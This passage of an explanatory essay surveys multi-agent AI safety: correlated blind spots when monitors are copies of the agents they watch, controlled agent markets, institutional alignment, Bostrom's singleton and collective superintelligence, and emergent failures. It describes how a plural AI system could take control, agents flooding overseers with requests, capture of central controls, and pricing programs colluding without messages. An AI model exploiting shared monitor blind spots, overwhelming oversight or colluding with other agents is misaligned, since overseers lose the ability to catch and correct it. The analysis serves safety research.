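Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each layer misses one dangerous event in ten and the misses are unrelated, all four miss one event in 10,000, but if the same trick gets past every layer, they miss one in ten. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents may be copies of one model, which would reduce conflict between them. But if the monitors are also copies of that model, they are likely to have the same blind spots as the agents they watch.

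The proposal's biggest weakness is that its controls work only inside a market that somebody has set up to be controlled. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), classifies agent economies by whether people design them or they emerge spontaneously, and by how open they are to the human economy. It treats the spontaneous, fully open kind, where AI agents buy, sell and work alongside people, as the default. A patchwork that emerged there would be outside the controlled market.

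Sealing the market off would also make it much less useful, since agents earn money by affecting the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and also warn that agents could send human overseers more requests than anyone can check, and that powerful people, or the patchwork itself, could take over the central controls. The market can only supplement ordinary alignment work, because each agent still has to be aligned individually.

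### Aligning institutions

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect intelligence to grow like a city, and they want alignment to work more like a city's institutions. Developers now align models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Their paper, *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, compares this method to a parent correcting a child and argues that it cannot scale to billions of agents. The paper proposes "institutional alignment", in which agents have defined roles and follow rules that other agents enforce.

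The arrangement is modelled on a courtroom, which works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a juror must do, whoever fills the role. Governments would also have AIs to check other AIs. For example, a labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether another branch's risk assessment meets constitutional standards. People would still hold some of the roles.

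But courts depend on who fills the roles. If the judge, both lawyers and the whole jury were copies of one model, they might all make the same mistake, and court procedure would not expose it. Human institutions also rely on most people following the rules when nobody is watching, and on no defendant being vastly more capable than the court. The essay does not explain how to secure either condition with AI. Its proposal makes sense as an addition to aligning individual models, but not as a replacement.

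### How a plural system could take control

A world of many AIs could still have one AI in control. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. This could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. A singleton "need not be monolithic" and, like a democracy, could contain a huge variety of agents with different goals. It could also arise without a ruler, if all sufficiently advanced agents came to share the same values. A billion AI copies with the same aims could therefore form a singleton, even if each specialised in different work.

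A plural system could also be far more capable than people. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* describes a "collective superintelligence" made up of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many fields. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's discussion of one chapter, such a system can improve by adding minds or organising them better. People could be better than every agent in a collective at some things and still be unable to compete with the whole, just as no single engineer can compete with an aircraft manufacturer.

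The summary adds that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A collective could design a single mind that thinks faster or better than its members, so advanced AI that starts out divided may not stay divided.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that no singleton could hold together. Even if its specialised departments agreed on ultimate values, they would develop their own politics, as armies, industries and intelligence agencies do. Without an outside enemy, nothing would force them to cooperate. The essay also cites mathematical results, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as a sign that no system can fully predict its own behaviour, and notes that MIRI researchers failed to design an agent with provably stable values.

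The comparison with human departments is weaker for copies of an AI, which have no careers or budgets to protect unless their training gives them something similar. The theorems limit what a system can prove about itself, but people cooperate without such proofs. A singleton might well be hard to keep stable, but the essay does not show that a stable one is impossible. Even if the Palladium essay is right, it offers little comfort, because it predicts an endless struggle between superhuman AIs in a future that may have no place for people as they are now.

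### Dangers that division lessens, leaves and adds

Division would reduce the risk that one mistaken goal controls everything. Bostrom points out that when one country goes badly wrong, others may overtake it, take in its people or give reformers an example to follow. A bad singleton, meaning a single power that governs the whole world, would have no neighbours to do this. AIs with different training might likewise expose one another's faults. Developers can also limit the harm from any one agent by restricting its access, so that an agent that pays invoices, for example, cannot read medical records.

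These benefits are hard to combine with those of shared aims. Copies of one model are less likely to conflict, but they are poor checks on one another. Agents that differ enough to be good checks are more likely to have conflicting aims.

Division would do little to prevent deliberate misuse. A service that designs medicines might design a poison if a customer asked for one, and Drexler expects advanced services to make malicious people more powerful. He also expects some services to be harmful but popular, as addictive games are now. Narrow agents can also have bad aims, and an agent that knows only about finance can do a great deal of damage if it controls a bank's money.

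Conflict between the parts is a new danger. Groups of AIs with different aims might compete for computers and energy, or build weapons because they expect their rivals to. This could badly harm people even if none of the AIs intended it. Bostrom's main argument for a good singleton is that it could prevent such arms races.

Competition could also weaken safety. If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, customers may choose one without them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

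Some failures would have no single cause. For example, ten trading agents might each follow a rule to sell when the price drops by 5 per cent. The rule protects each agent from large losses, but if each sale lowers the price enough to trigger the next, all ten sell within seconds and the price collapses. Programs can also do harm together without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. It may be unclear who is to blame in such cases, so they suggest making the whole group legally liable, as the law does with companies.

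Failures like these are also hard to find in advance. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and being sure that the whole system is safe. Every agent might pass its tests even though some combination of agents can do something dangerous. A system of 100 agents has 161,700 possible groups of three, so testers would have to guess which combinations to test.
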